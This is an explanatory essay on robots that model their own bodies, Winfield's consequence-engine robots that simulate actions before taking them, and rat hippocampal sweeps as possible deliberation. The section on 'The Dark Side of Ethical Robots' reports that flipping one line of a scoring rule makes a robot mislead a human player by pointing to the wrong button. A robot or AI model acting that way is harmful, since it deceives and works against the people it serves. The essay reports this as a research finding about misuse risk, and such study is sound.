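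Ashby's homeostat also acted to find out what worked, but each of its trials was an attempt to reach its goal, whereas the Cornell robot could learn from movements that did not move it from its place. Bongard (2007) calls these gentle rocking motions and says the robot then rehearsed its walking internally before attempting it. The earlier experiment limited test movements to 30° either way, because a robot with no model of itself might damage itself.

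The tests recorded the robot's tilt, but to score a gait, the models had to predict distance, which the tests never measured. They could do this because each model was a simulated body that could walk as well as tilt. A network that had only learned to predict tilt from motor commands could not have scored a gait.

The robot never weighed learning against walking, because the researchers had fixed the number of tests at 16. Some agents do weigh the two because their objective includes gaining information, as in certain simulations of an animal at a fork in a maze.

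### How well it worked

The researchers compared the robot's method with two others that used random test movements. One made all 16 movements before building its models. The other alternated between moving and modelling, as the robot did, but did not use the disagreement. All three methods used about the same amount of computation, and the researchers ran each one 30 times on the intact robot and 30 times after damage.

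| | Random tests, then modelling | Random tests, alternating with modelling | Tests chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct body plan | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average error of the model, intact robot | 9.6 cm | 9.7 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Average error in the length of the damaged leg | 5.6 cm | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm |

Each method had only 30 runs, so the difference between 13 successes and 8 could easily be luck. The differences in average error are much larger than chance would explain, so choosing tests by disagreement probably helped. Alternating between random movements and modelling made little difference. Even the best method found the robot's shape in fewer than half of its runs. In the earlier experiment, where the robot held nine random poses, Bongard and colleagues got the whole body plan right in one run out of ten.

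The robot could not check its model against its real body, but it could measure how much its 15 models still disagreed. Across the 30 runs, more disagreement tended to go with larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The researchers picked the run whose models agreed most, and its best model had the correct shape. They then ran the search for a gait 30 times in this model, from different starting points, and tried each resulting gait on the floor. These gaits moved the robot clearly forward, while 30 random sequences of movements did not. The real distances differed somewhat from the predicted ones, most likely because the simulation could not predict friction well, or which way the robot would tip from a symmetrical posture. Scientific American compares the robot's chosen gait, in which it built up enough momentum to throw its body forward, to an inchworm's.

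The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg, leaving 9.7 cm. The robot resumed testing itself, starting from its best model. This problem was easier because the program kept the old body plan and could change only the sizes of the limbs. The robot found the short leg, searched for a new gait in the corrected model, and hobbled forward again.

Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, got much worse results when they tried their own version of the method on a six-legged robot, both intact and with three kinds of damage. Each run took about 250 minutes, and none found a working gait. Sometimes the model had the wrong shape. In other cases a gait worked in the simulation but made the real robot fall over or go backward. The test was not neutral, because Koos and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they ran each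 condition only five times. Still, the results suggest that the success at Cornell depended on using a fairly simple robot.

Koos and colleagues' robot keeps its old self-model after damage and uses 25 short walks to learn to estimate how far off the model's prediction will be for any given gait. It then looks for a gait that the model predicts will be fast and for which the expected error is small, which makes it less likely to pick a gait just because the model is wrong about it. If a leg is missing, for example, the old model is still nearly right about gaits that hold that leg in the air. The whole process takes about 20 minutes. An ordinary insect-like gait took the robot 78 cm in three seconds when it was intact but at most 26 cm when it was damaged. The gaits it found after damage typically covered between 30 and 65 cm.

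Relearning the model still has an advantage when the damage is severe. According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), it takes more data than adjusting the controller directly but can cope with very large changes, while direct adjustment often relies on the damaged robot behaving much as it did before. *Diffusion-Based Body Schema Learning Enabling Abnormal-State Adaptation in Musculoskeletal Robots* (2026) tested learned body models on torn muscles and jammed motors, though only in simulation. Of three kinds of network, the one that processed all the sensor and motor signals at once, without first compressing them, adapted most reliably.

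### Learning the body from pictures

Later robots in this line learn their shape from camera recordings of themselves. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) put five depth cameras around a robot arm and recorded it in 7,888 random positions. From these recordings, a network learned to predict how far a given point in space would be from the arm's surface at a given set of joint angles.

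A planner can use this network to check a movement before the arm makes it. In simulation, the researchers gave the planner 100 targets to reach around a 20 cm block. It produced 95 paths that it predicted would avoid collisions, and 92 did. To diagnose a fault on the real arm, the program searches for the joint angles that best explain what the cameras show and compares them with the angles it commanded. If one joint seems to stay at 90° whatever the command, its motor is broken. If all the angles match but the shape is wrong, something has changed the arm, such as a plastic stick that the researchers attached to its end. Correcting the network took about 50 new observations and eight minutes of training.

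In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson used only one ordinary camera. They collected 12,000 small images of an arm with four joints and trained a network to predict the arm's silhouette for any set of joint angles. The network takes up 333 kilobytes, compared with 1.1 megabytes for the one that Chen and colleagues trained. When the researchers put a bent part in the arm, the camera image no longer matched the predicted one. After they retrained the network on new images, its predictions matched again.

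These arms don't choose their tests by looking for disagreement between models. Chen and colleagues moved theirs at random, and recording took more than 17 hours at about eight seconds per position. That is practical for an arm bolted to a table, but a damaged robot on another planet, one of the uses Bongard had in mind, might fall before it had collected enough data.

The pictures also have to show only the robot. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) points out that Hu and colleagues' method relies on clean silhouettes against a white background, and adds a step that removes noise and clutter. A humanoid robot in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) has a harder problem because several bodies are in view. The robot identifies its own body as the one that moves when it sends a command to its motors, as the review *Self-Evolving AI for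 Humanoids* (2026) explains. It then learns a three-dimensional model of that body. In one test, a person puts a small light on a table, and the robot searches for the angles of seven arm joints that would bring the model's hand to the light.

These models predict which points in space the body will occupy but, unlike the four-legged robot's model, leave out weight and balance. The humanoid therefore needs external support when it copies a person's whole-body movements.

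### What the self-model leaves out

None of these robots has a model of the process that selects its actions. The four-legged robot's self-model contains its legs and hinges and takes motor commands as input, but it doesn't represent the search that produces those commands. If the researchers had made that search half as long, or asked for a backward gait, the robot would have walked differently while its self-model stayed the same. Craik's small-scale model might include both the organism's body and its further decisions, but the Cornell robot models only its body.

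A robot in *Know Your Body* (2026) is designed to choose its commands with one network and model its body separately. The network was trained on images and text and stays fixed. The robot updates its body model, which relates each command to the movement it will cause. When it corrects this model, it can also reinterpret earlier events. For example, it may find that a grasp failed because its gripper was shorter than it had assumed. But the robot learns nothing from these corrections about why the network chose that grasp.

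When the 2006 experiment appeared, Lipson claimed that it shed light on machine consciousness, "which is all about internal models" (*New Kind Of Robot Developed At Cornell*, 2006). This assumes what it needs to show, that having an internal model makes a machine conscious. The heating program in the Indiana house has an internal model too, and nobody thinks it is conscious. The program also models the heat pump through which it acts, so requiring a model of oneself would not clearly rule it out.

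Hu and colleagues call a robot's ability to simulate itself a leap towards self-awareness, and they compare their arm to a person looking in a mirror, though they acknowledge that robots are still very limited compared with living things. The mirror comparison is generous, because the hard part for most animals is recognising the reflection as their own, and the researchers did that part for the arm by separating it from everything else in the picture. The comparison suits the humanoid better, since it does pick itself out. The humanoid also does more than Walter's tortoise, which danced in front of a mirror without representing its body at all, but it still recognises only a body.

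Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska, in *Understanding the sense of self through robotics*, distinguish a minimal self from an extended one, and describe an emerging view that layers of predictive models could produce the main features of both in a robot. A learned body model could reasonably be one of those layers. It helps a robot predict the results of its options more accurately, including gaits it has never tried, and so choose among them on a better basis.

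The four-legged robot has no model of its own search, but it hardly needs one because, unlike the waiting cart's controller, it picks a whole gait and carries it out without reconsidering.

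## Robots that simulate their next action before taking it

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and his colleagues built small wheeled robots that, unlike the four-legged robot, choose their next action twice a second. They also predict other robots' actions as well as their own. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested whether such a robot could protect somebody else, even by putting itself at risk.

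### The consequence engine

Winfield calls the part of the robot that makes predictions a consequence engine. It is a simulator that contains a copy of the robot's body, a copy of its control program, and a model of its surroundings, including anyone else who is moving about. The engine runs the following loop.

1. A tracking system supplies the present position and heading of every robot.
2. The engine takes each action the robot could do next and simulates it for ten seconds, while the simulated others move too.
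3. An evaluator turns each result into danger scores, one for the robot and one for each of the others.
4. A set of safety and ethical rules combines these scores.
5. The action selector in the robot's ordinary controller carries out the action with the best score.

Half a second later, the engine starts again from new positions and keeps nothing from the last round. The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it can simulate 300 seconds, which is enough for 30 actions of ten seconds each. Each action is a drive to one point on a grid, six points by five, that the designers laid over a one-metre square around the hazard and the robot's goal. (The simulator ran on a laptop and the tracking relied on cameras around the arena, so the engine was inside the robot only in design.)

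Unlike Ashby's homeostat, this robot can discard a bad action without trying it in the world. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "Popperian creatures" for animals that can do this, and Winfield and his co-workers later described their robot as a simple artificial Popperian creature.

To explain the scoring, Winfield and colleagues imagine a robot and a human both approaching a hole. The robot has four possible actions. Danger is scored from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and a slow collision scores 4.

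| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |

If every action leaves the human equally safe, the robot takes one that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that leaves the human least unsafe, which here is the collision. Winfield and colleagues point out that this rule closely matches Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction.

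The rule gives the robot's own safety no weight once its actions make a difference to the human. A robot that added the two danger scores would also choose the collision here, since it totals 8 and the other actions total 10 or 20. But if a collision scored 6 for both the robot and the human, the rule would still select it, while the adding robot would reject its total of 12 and stand still or turn left, and the human would fall in.

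The working robot used a sum in which one term drew it toward its goal and a stronger term drew it toward any robot that the simulation showed to be in danger. The engine then penalised actions whose predicted results were dangerous.

In a post on the robotics site Robohub, Winfield says that the engine doesn't control the robot but acts as a governor, indicating only which actions to avoid. This description fits a robot avoiding a hole better than one rescuing a human. If the engine marks down every action except the one that blocks the human's path, it effectively determines what the robot does.

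### One robot in danger, then two

The robot with the engine was called A, after Asimov. A second robot, H, stood in for a human. H drove straight ahead and avoided obstacles, but could not detect the hole, a 60 cm square that existed only in the software. A could save H only by getting in its way, so that H would turn to avoid A.

| Robots in the arena | Result |
|---|---|
| A alone | A avoided the hole in every run |
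| A and H | A saved H in every run |
| A, H and H2 | In 33 runs, A saved both 3 times, one 16 times and neither 14 times |

In the third trial, H and another robot, H2, started at equal distances from the hole. In one of the runs where A saved neither, it detected the danger to both at 5.7 seconds but had missed its chance to help by 10.5 seconds. It then turned round and drove on to its goal.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield explains that in the videos A clearly had time to rescue one robot, but would start toward H, turn toward H2 almost at once, and lose the time it needed. He wrote that A "changes its mind". When a reader objected that there was no mind to make up, Winfield agreed that he had gone too far, but maintained that the robot does change its decision.

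The successes in this trial depended on noise in the robots' starting positions and times. Because of this noise, the engine sometimes detected danger to one robot first, and A had time to divert that robot before the engine detected danger to the other. In three runs, A then reached the second robot as well.

### Why the rescuer wavered

Suppose A can save either H or H2 but not both. By the danger scores above, the robot it saves gets a 4 and the other gets a 10, so the total is 14 either way. The total is still 14 when A has gone part of the way to H, as long as it could still reach H2 instead. A's progress toward H therefore doesn't count in favour of continuing, and a small tracking error can make it turn toward H2 at the next cycle.

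An invented example shows how this can lose both H and H2. A starts three steps from H's path and three steps from H2's path, in opposite directions, and has six cycles to reach one of them. It can move one step per cycle. Reversing takes a whole cycle, but A's model leaves this out. The scores in the table are for a robot that re-evaluates its options every cycle. The last column shows a robot that keeps its current action unless another scores more than 1 higher.

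| Cycle | Danger if A goes to H | Danger if A goes to H2 | Fresh choice each cycle | With the commitment rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 14.2 | Moves toward H | Moves toward H |
| 2 | 14.3 | 14.1 | Reverses | Moves toward H |
| 3 | 14.2 | 14.1 | Moves toward H2, back to the start | Reaches H |
| 4 | 14.1 | 14.3 | Reverses | H2 is out of reach |

After four cycles, the robot without the rule is three steps from both paths with two cycles left, so H and H2 both fall in. The robot with the rule saves H. It needs the rule only at cycle 2, because after that H2 is too far away to be a competing option.

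Equal scores cause this failure only when the model is also inaccurate. If the model included the time for reversing, A would predict at cycle 4 that it could no longer reach H, so it would continue toward H2 and arrive just in time. With a perfect model, A might still waver, but it would never give up its last chance of a rescue, because it could always complete its latest plan. Wavering uses up the spare time, after which even a slightly optimistic prediction makes the rescue fail. Some of the 14 failures were probably like this, since A's engine modeled the others as traveling in perfectly straight lines, and they didn't. The term that drew A toward robots in danger may also have contributed, because it rewarded approaching them and not only reaching them in time.

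However, starting afresh let the engine replace its old predictions with more accurate ones as A approached H, much as replanning corrects a predictive controller. A commitment rule can keep this advantage, since the engine can still simulate every option from new positions and only has to store which action is under way.

The rule can keep A on the wrong course when the situation really changes. Suppose A has set off toward H, and H turns away from the hole by itself. Continuing toward H now has a predicted danger of 10, because H2 would fall in, while going to H2 has a predicted danger of 4. A margin of 1 lets A switch, but a margin of 7 would keep it heading toward H, which no longer needs rescuing. A margin of 0.1, though, would not have prevented the first reversal in the table. The designer has to set the margin above the usual noise and below any difference that matters, and that range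 may be narrow.

Winfield and colleagues deliberately added no rule for choosing between H and H2, because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide whom to save. That is a fair reason for not ranking the two, but a weaker one for leaving out a commitment rule. Such a rule would only make the robot finish a rescue it had started, without ranking H and H2, since chance would still determine which one it saved.

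In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) gave a humanoid robot an engine that overrides its current action only if the best option scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best. This prevented needless switching, but they tested it with just one robot in danger. If two rescues were equally good, neither would lead by 0.2, so under this rule the robot would continue its original errand and rescue neither robot. It would need a way to break the tie at the start as well as a reason not to switch later.

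A robot may treat people unequally even if its program doesn't rank them. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the dilemma on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. At each step, each of two humans had a 50 percent chance of moving toward the hole, and the robot could go to any square in a straight line. The program didn't put human 1 before human 2, yet human 1 never fell in, while human 2 had a 72 percent chance of falling in. The robot always moved first to the same far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, which put the hole between it and human 2.

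Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine separately, with every combination of four possible outcomes for each of four actions. They proved that it never selects an action it predicts will let a human fall in, unless it predicts the same for all the others. The proof guarantees that the engine ranks actions correctly given its predictions, but not that the predictions are accurate, and it covers only one action at a time. As they acknowledge, the engine can't predict that an action will lead to a position from which every further action is bad. Human 2's trouble started with a move that looked harmless when the robot made it.

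A's engine has a similar gap in its model of itself. It contains a copy of A's controller but no copy of the engine, so it predicts that A will spend ten seconds driving to H, even though A will choose again in half a second. The cart that kept delaying its push made the same kind of mistake.

### Crossing a crowded corridor

In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) used the engine to keep the robot itself safe. The robot had to travel the length of a corridor, 2.2 metres by 1 metre, while five other robots moved about in it at random. If another robot came within 22 cm at any point in the simulation of an action, the engine counted that action as dangerous and scored it below any safe action. For comparison, the same robot also drove straight for the far end, using its infrared sensors to avoid the others. It made 54 runs with each method,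 from matching starting positions.

| | Infrared sensors only | With the consequence engine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the time with another robot within 22 cm | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Average time to cross | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |
| Average distance covered | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |

The robot with the engine was in danger for a much smaller share of its run, but took 61 percent longer and travelled 37 percent further. When Blum and colleagues simulated the whole experiment, the engine reduced the share of time in danger from 22.3 percent to 0.35 percent. The improvement was larger in simulation because the engine's model and the simulated corridor came from the same software.

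It's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from prediction. The engine received the positions of nearby robots from the tracking cameras, while the simpler version's sensors had a range of only a few centimetres, well short of the 22 cm it was supposed to keep from other robots. A fairer comparison would have been a robot that had the same camera data and just steered away from anything close. The engine would still have had the advantage of predicting how the other robots would turn when they met a wall or each other.

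Simulating further ahead might not have helped. Some robot will come too close eventually, whatever the smart robot does, so with an unlimited horizon every action would look dangerous and the smart robot would be paralysed. Blum and colleagues kept the horizon between 7.5 and 15 seconds. If an action looked safe, the engine simulated it for 50 percent longer next time. If it looked dangerous, the engine cut the time by 20 percent and immediately simulated it again. They also suggest giving distant dangers less weight, though they didn't need to do this.

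In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018), two robots with consequence engines approached each other like pedestrians on a pavement. Each predicted that the other would keep moving in its current direction. They passed without difficulty in four of five runs. In the fifth, both turned into each other's way at the same moment and briefly dodged back and forth before getting past. Each robot's prediction was wrong because its model of the other left out the other's consequence engine, so this wavering, unlike A's, could occur without equal scores.

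### One line of code

The scoring rule can change what a robot does even if its options and predictions stay the same. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed this with two humanoid robots and a version of the shell game. One robot stood in for a human player, who had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other robot had this information and five options: do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button. It worked out the player's goal from the direction she walked, and assumed she would go wherever it pointed.

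The robot scored each predicted result with the formula

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. Someone standing at the wrong button gets a q of 0.08, and someone a metre away from it gets almost 1. The robot calculated this for the player (q_h) and for itself (q_e), and one line of its program determined what it did with the two numbers. To make the robot helpful, the researchers set the score to q_h. To make it competitive, they set it to q_e, and to make it aggressive, to −q_h.

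The player's scores for three of the options show the effect of the minus sign.

| Player is heading for | Robot does nothing | Robot points to correct button | Robot points to wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct button | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Wrong button | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The helpful robot looked for the highest number in the row. It left the player alone when she was right and pointed to the correct button when she was wrong. The aggressive robot looked for the lowest number. It pointed to the wrong button when she was right and did nothing when she was already making a mistake. The competitive robot always went to the correct button itself, and blocked the player if she was heading there too.

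Vanderelst and Winfield admit that this is hardly surprising. It follows directly from the formula a* = argmax U(M(s, a)), in which U can change while M stays the same. Predicting what will help a person takes the same knowledge as predicting what will harm her, so a manufacturer, a careless user or a hacker could turn a helpful robot against people with very little work. Because of this risk, Vanderelst and Winfield doubt whether driverless cars and other safety-critical robots should make ethical decisions at all. A robot with no model of people would be harder to misuse in this way, but it also couldn't have pointed to the correct button.

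The humanoid of 2017 had a more elaborate scoring rule. If an action left the human's safety score at 0.75 or below, only that score counted. Otherwise, the rule combined the robot's own safety with whether it was obeying an order. The robot avoided a dangerous place unless it was ordered to walk there. When the human was heading into danger, the robot blocked her path first and then carried out its order. Each of these acts follows from the order in which the rule applies its three numbers, though an observer might credit the robot with courage or loyalty.

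### Winfield's denial

The 2014 paper describes a robot that can sometimes "choose actions" that compromise its own safety. Winfield uses "choose" more strictly in the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016). There he attributes the robot's good behavior to its programming, denies that it chooses to behave that way, and calls it an ethical zombie.

Winfield's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015) uses four categories from the philosopher James Moor. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose use has good or bad consequences, such as a knife. An implicit ethical agent is designed to avoid harm, such as a blunt plastic knife for airline meals. An explicit ethical agent can reason about ethics, and a full ethical agent can also make moral judgements and justify them, as adult humans can. Winfield classes his robot as an explicit ethical agent because it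 models the consequences of its actions and applies ethical rules to them, but he denies that it is a full ethical agent.

A may not qualify even for the third category, explicit ethical agents. In Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor says that such agents act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics", and can find reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. A had only one principle, and when it applied equally to two robots, A failed to act on it for either of them in 14 of 33 runs.

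One of Winfield's two reasons for denying that the robot is a full ethical agent is that it can't justify its decisions afterwards. An engineer could partly fix this by having the robot report its scores, which would show why it preferred a collision to a fall. But the robot still couldn't explain or defend why a collision scores 4 instead of 6.

Winfield's other reason, that hard-coded rules compel the robot to decide as it does, bears more directly on choice. But this rules out choice only if no programmed process can be a choice, which Winfield assumes without argument. A's program works by comparing about 30 actions, and different predictions would have led to a different act. The noise in the third trial made A's behaviour less predictable, but it doesn't help settle whether A chooses, because a rescue that depends on which robot happened to start a moment earlier is no more A's own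 choice than one the program fixed in advance.

If Winfield is right, an agent can have options, a model of itself and others, and a standard for scoring the results, and still not choose. People must then be responsible for what it does, as Vanderelst and Winfield say they always must be. The researchers would be responsible for the 14 double failures, since they decided not to break the tie. Dennis and colleagues would be responsible for what happened to human 2, although they never decided to put human 1 first.

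His denial leaves open what the robot would need to choose. A robot that could examine and revise its own scores would come closer to choosing, if the objection is that somebody else wrote its scoring rule and could reverse it with a minus sign. But if the objection is that the same readings and the same program always produce the same act, no improvement to the program would help, and the objection might apply to people too.

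## A fork in a maze: rats and simulated agents that look ahead

Winfield knew how his robot compared its options because he and his colleagues had written its program. With a rat, experimenters have to find out whether it compares options at all. A rat in a maze sometimes stops at a junction and turns its head toward one path and then the other before running on. In the 1930s the psychologists Muenzinger, Gentry and Tolman suggested that the rat is imagining where each path would take it, and they called the behaviour vicarious trial and error. If they were right, the rat predicts and scores its options much as the robot does.

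### Pausing at the junction

*A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* describes one of Tolman's tasks, in which rats chose between two rooms. A black door led to a reward and a white door to an empty room. The rats turned their heads from door to door more often as they began to learn the task, and less often once their performance had settled.

Rodents pause like this mainly when a decision is hard, according to the review *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*. They do it when the maze is new, the two outcomes are almost equally good, the rewards have changed, or the evidence conflicts. They stop pausing when a simple rule such as "always turn left at this cue" is enough. In *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, rats ran many laps of a maze in each session. On eight of the first ten laps, they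 paused and turned their heads more than they did after lap 50, but laps 10 to 50 did not clearly differ from later ones.

This is when deliberation would be most useful, but there are simpler explanations. A rat that looks from a black door to a white one may just be checking which is which. Wavering can also be a sign that the agent has not settled on an option, as it was in Winfield's robot.

Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, damaged the hippocampus, a part of the brain that supports memory and navigation, in one group of rats and gave another group a sham operation. The rats had to find a reward whose location changed from time to time, and those with damage chose less accurately. The sham-operated rats looked back and forth more before they had found the reward than on later trials, but the rats with damage did not. So the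 looking depends partly on the hippocampus, at least in a task that requires memory for places. Researchers had to record from the hippocampus to learn what it does while the rat looks.

### Reading a position from the hippocampus

Many neurons in the hippocampus are place cells, each of which fires mostly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. An experimenter can record where each cell fires as a rat moves around, and then infer a place from the cells' firing.

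Suppose cell A fires 20 times a second when the rat is in the left arm and once a second elsewhere, and cell B does the same for the junction. In a window of 50 milliseconds, A fires once and B doesn't fire. If the firing is random at these rates, this pattern has a probability of 0.35 for a rat in the left arm and 0.0175 for a rat at the junction. The pattern therefore favours the left arm by 20 to 1, even if a camera shows the rat at the junction.

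Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded groups of cells in CA3, a region of the hippocampus, while rats ran through mazes with T-shaped junctions, and reconstructed positions from the cells' activity. As a rat decided, the reconstructed position moved ahead of its body, first down one path and then down the other. These sweeps went ahead of the rat more than behind it, so they probably didn't just reflect where it had been. Craik had called the physiological evidence for a small-scale model scanty, and these recordings were much better evidence than he had.

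In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (2019, published in *Cell* in 2020), Kay, Chung and colleagues found a faster and more regular alternation. When a rat moves, activity in its hippocampus rises and falls about eight times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. As the rats approached a fork, the cells represented one arm during one 125-millisecond cycle and the other arm during the next. A rat that took a second to reach the fork would represent each arm about four times. Some cells fired only on every other cycle, and this skipping was strongest just before the rats had to turn left or right.

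Comrie, Frank and Kay (2022) argue in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* that such firing may represent possibilities in general, including places the animal is not about to visit. If so, the rat at the fork has something like a set of two options.

### Sweeps with no decision to make

The alternation also occurs when the rat has nothing to decide. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) recorded from 16 rats looking for crumbs in an open box 1.5 metres square. They recorded 384 to 1,522 cells at a time, mostly in the entorhinal cortex, a major source of input to the hippocampus, and in the neighbouring parasubiculum.

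In each theta cycle, the reconstructed position swept out from the rat in a straight line. The average sweep was 22.5 cm long and pointed 24° to one side of the rat's head, and the next one usually pointed to the other side. Three sweeps in a row alternated 80 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent when the researchers shuffled their order. The researchers detected a sweep in 48 percent of cycles on average, but in 73 percent for the three rats with more than 1,000 recorded cells. They therefore probably missed many sweeps that were too faint to detect. Place cells in the hippocampus produced similar sweeps about 19 milliseconds later, as if the signal had come from the entorhinal cortex.

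The sweeps also extended off the edges of a raised track and through the walls of the box, where no rat could go. A rat is unlikely to regard running through a wall as an option. The alternation continued in REM sleep, when people do most of their dreaming.

Vollan and colleagues suggest that alternating is an efficient way to cover the surrounding space. They simulated an agent that always aimed its next sweep where it would overlap least with earlier ones, and the agent soon settled into alternating about 33° to either side of its path. The simulated agent compares directions to choose each sweep, but a brain could alternate without making that comparison. If cells respond less for a moment after firing strongly, a sweep to the left will make the next one go right. Ji, Chu and colleagues (2025) built a model on this principle in *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate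 adaptation*.

If sweeps run in a straight line at an angle to the rat's heading, we need to explain why earlier researchers saw them follow the arms of a maze. The decoder may be the reason, because a decoder built only from places the rat has visited can only output those places. Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, simulated a rat in a T-shaped maze with sweeps that did not depend on the maze's layout. Each sweep was 40 cm long and pointed 20° to the left or right. When the rat is 20 cm short of the junction, a left sweep ends about 18 cm beyond the crossbar and 14 cm to the left of the stem. The decoder has no data for that spot, so it outputs the closest match, about 14 cm along the left arm. In the simulation, the decoded position alternated between the two arms, although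 nothing in the model represented an arm as a place to go.

Nakano and colleagues then analysed recordings that Vollan's group had made from one rat in an M-shaped maze, with 287 cells in the hippocampus and 681 in and around the entorhinal cortex. The rat had to visit the left and right arms in turn, returning to the central arm after each. As it approached the fork, the hippocampal sweeps alternated between the arms, as Kay and colleagues had found. But they also alternated on the way back, when the rule allowed only one correct turn, and at outer corners, where there was only one way to go. Entorhinal cells for the matching direction consistently fired about 30 to 40 milliseconds before the hippocampal activity. The hippocampal activity also peaked before the rat reached the fork and then fell, which makes sense if the sweeps go straight on and overshoot the arms when the rat gets too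 close.

This undermines the fork as evidence of deliberation, but the result comes from a single animal. Vollan and colleagues acknowledge that training might bend the sweeps toward real paths. Nakano and colleagues also mention a 2024 preprint by Comrie and others, in which the hippocampus represented remote places differently when the rules and rewards changed during a session. Straight sweeps of 20 or 30 cm can't easily explain these findings.

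### What would show evaluation

Even if the sweeps do follow the arms, representing both arms is only part of comparing them. The rat also has to score them, and its choice has to depend on the scores. The predicting machine and the table machine responded differently when an experimenter interfered with a prediction, and the same kind of test would work for a rat.

One experiment would reduce the value of an option without giving the rat any new experience of the maze. Suppose the left arm holds banana pellets and the right arm holds chocolate, and the rat eats its fill of banana before the run. If the rat scores its options, reward-related parts of its brain should now respond more weakly after a sweep into the left arm, and it should turn right on its first try. The ventral striatum, deep in the front of the brain, is a reasonable place to look for this weaker response because some of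 its reward-related cells receive input from the hippocampus. Another experiment would block only the sweeps into one arm. If the rat uses sweeps to decide, its choices should shift.

Whether the sweeps predict the choice matters less. According to Nakano and colleagues, the sweeps at Kay's fork did not. That counts against the idea that rats simply go where they have swept most often, but the rats could still have been comparing their options, just as someone comparing two houses may spend an hour in each and then buy the second.

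Some experiments have interfered with the theta rhythm, though less precisely. Nakano and colleagues cite two 2021 studies of the medial septum, which helps to drive the rhythm. In the first, disturbing the septum reduced performance when the rat was on the return arm but not when it was running up the central arm toward the choice. In the second, stimulating the septum while the rat was on the central arm also had no effect. If rats chose an arm by evaluating sweeps on the way to the fork, these central-arm disturbances should probably have reduced performance. But they may have left some sweeps intact, and a trained rat in an alternation task only has to remember which arm it visited last.

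The rat may even have decided before it reaches the fork. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Tang, Shin and Jadhav (2021) could predict well above chance which arm a rat would take from activity in its hippocampus and prefrontal cortex (a region at the front of the brain that contributes to planning) while it was still on the shared central stem. When memory determines the right answer, the rat has little to evaluate, so such a task is a poor place to look for evaluation.

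Three groups published more flexible results in the summer of 2026. Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit*, had rats chase food that swung on a string from a fishing rod, so the researchers knew where the rat's attention was at every moment. Mesa (2026) reports in *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate* that the sweeps narrowed and pointed at the food, even when it was out of reach. If the rat lost track of the food, the sweeps turned toward the food before the rat did. Edvard Moser, who worked on the study, finds it "very tempting to call this attention", but adds that one would also have to show that the rat was ignoring other things.

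In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a maze of movable platforms. A rat waited on one platform for about ten seconds, until the researchers raised two neighbouring platforms and it could step onto either. It had learned which distant platform held the reward, but often had to take an indirect route to get there. The 137,651 sweeps the researchers analysed, from five rats, pointed toward the remembered goal more consistently than in the direction the rat was moving or facing. When the researchers changed the goal, the sweeps in the four rats they tested pointed toward the new one.

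Sweeps in the last five seconds of a wait pointed more consistently at the goal before correct choices than before incorrect ones. With only five rats, the statistical support is moderate, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for distance to the goal. Yu and colleagues conclude that the sweeps support planning. But the sweeps occurred before the rat knew which two platforms it would choose between, so they can't have been a comparison of the two. They also didn't predict which way the rat would move next. A signal like this gives the rat the direction of its goal from memory, much as the homing torpedo gets its target's direction from a sensor. A rat could choose well by taking whichever platform lies closer to that direction, without predicting anything further.

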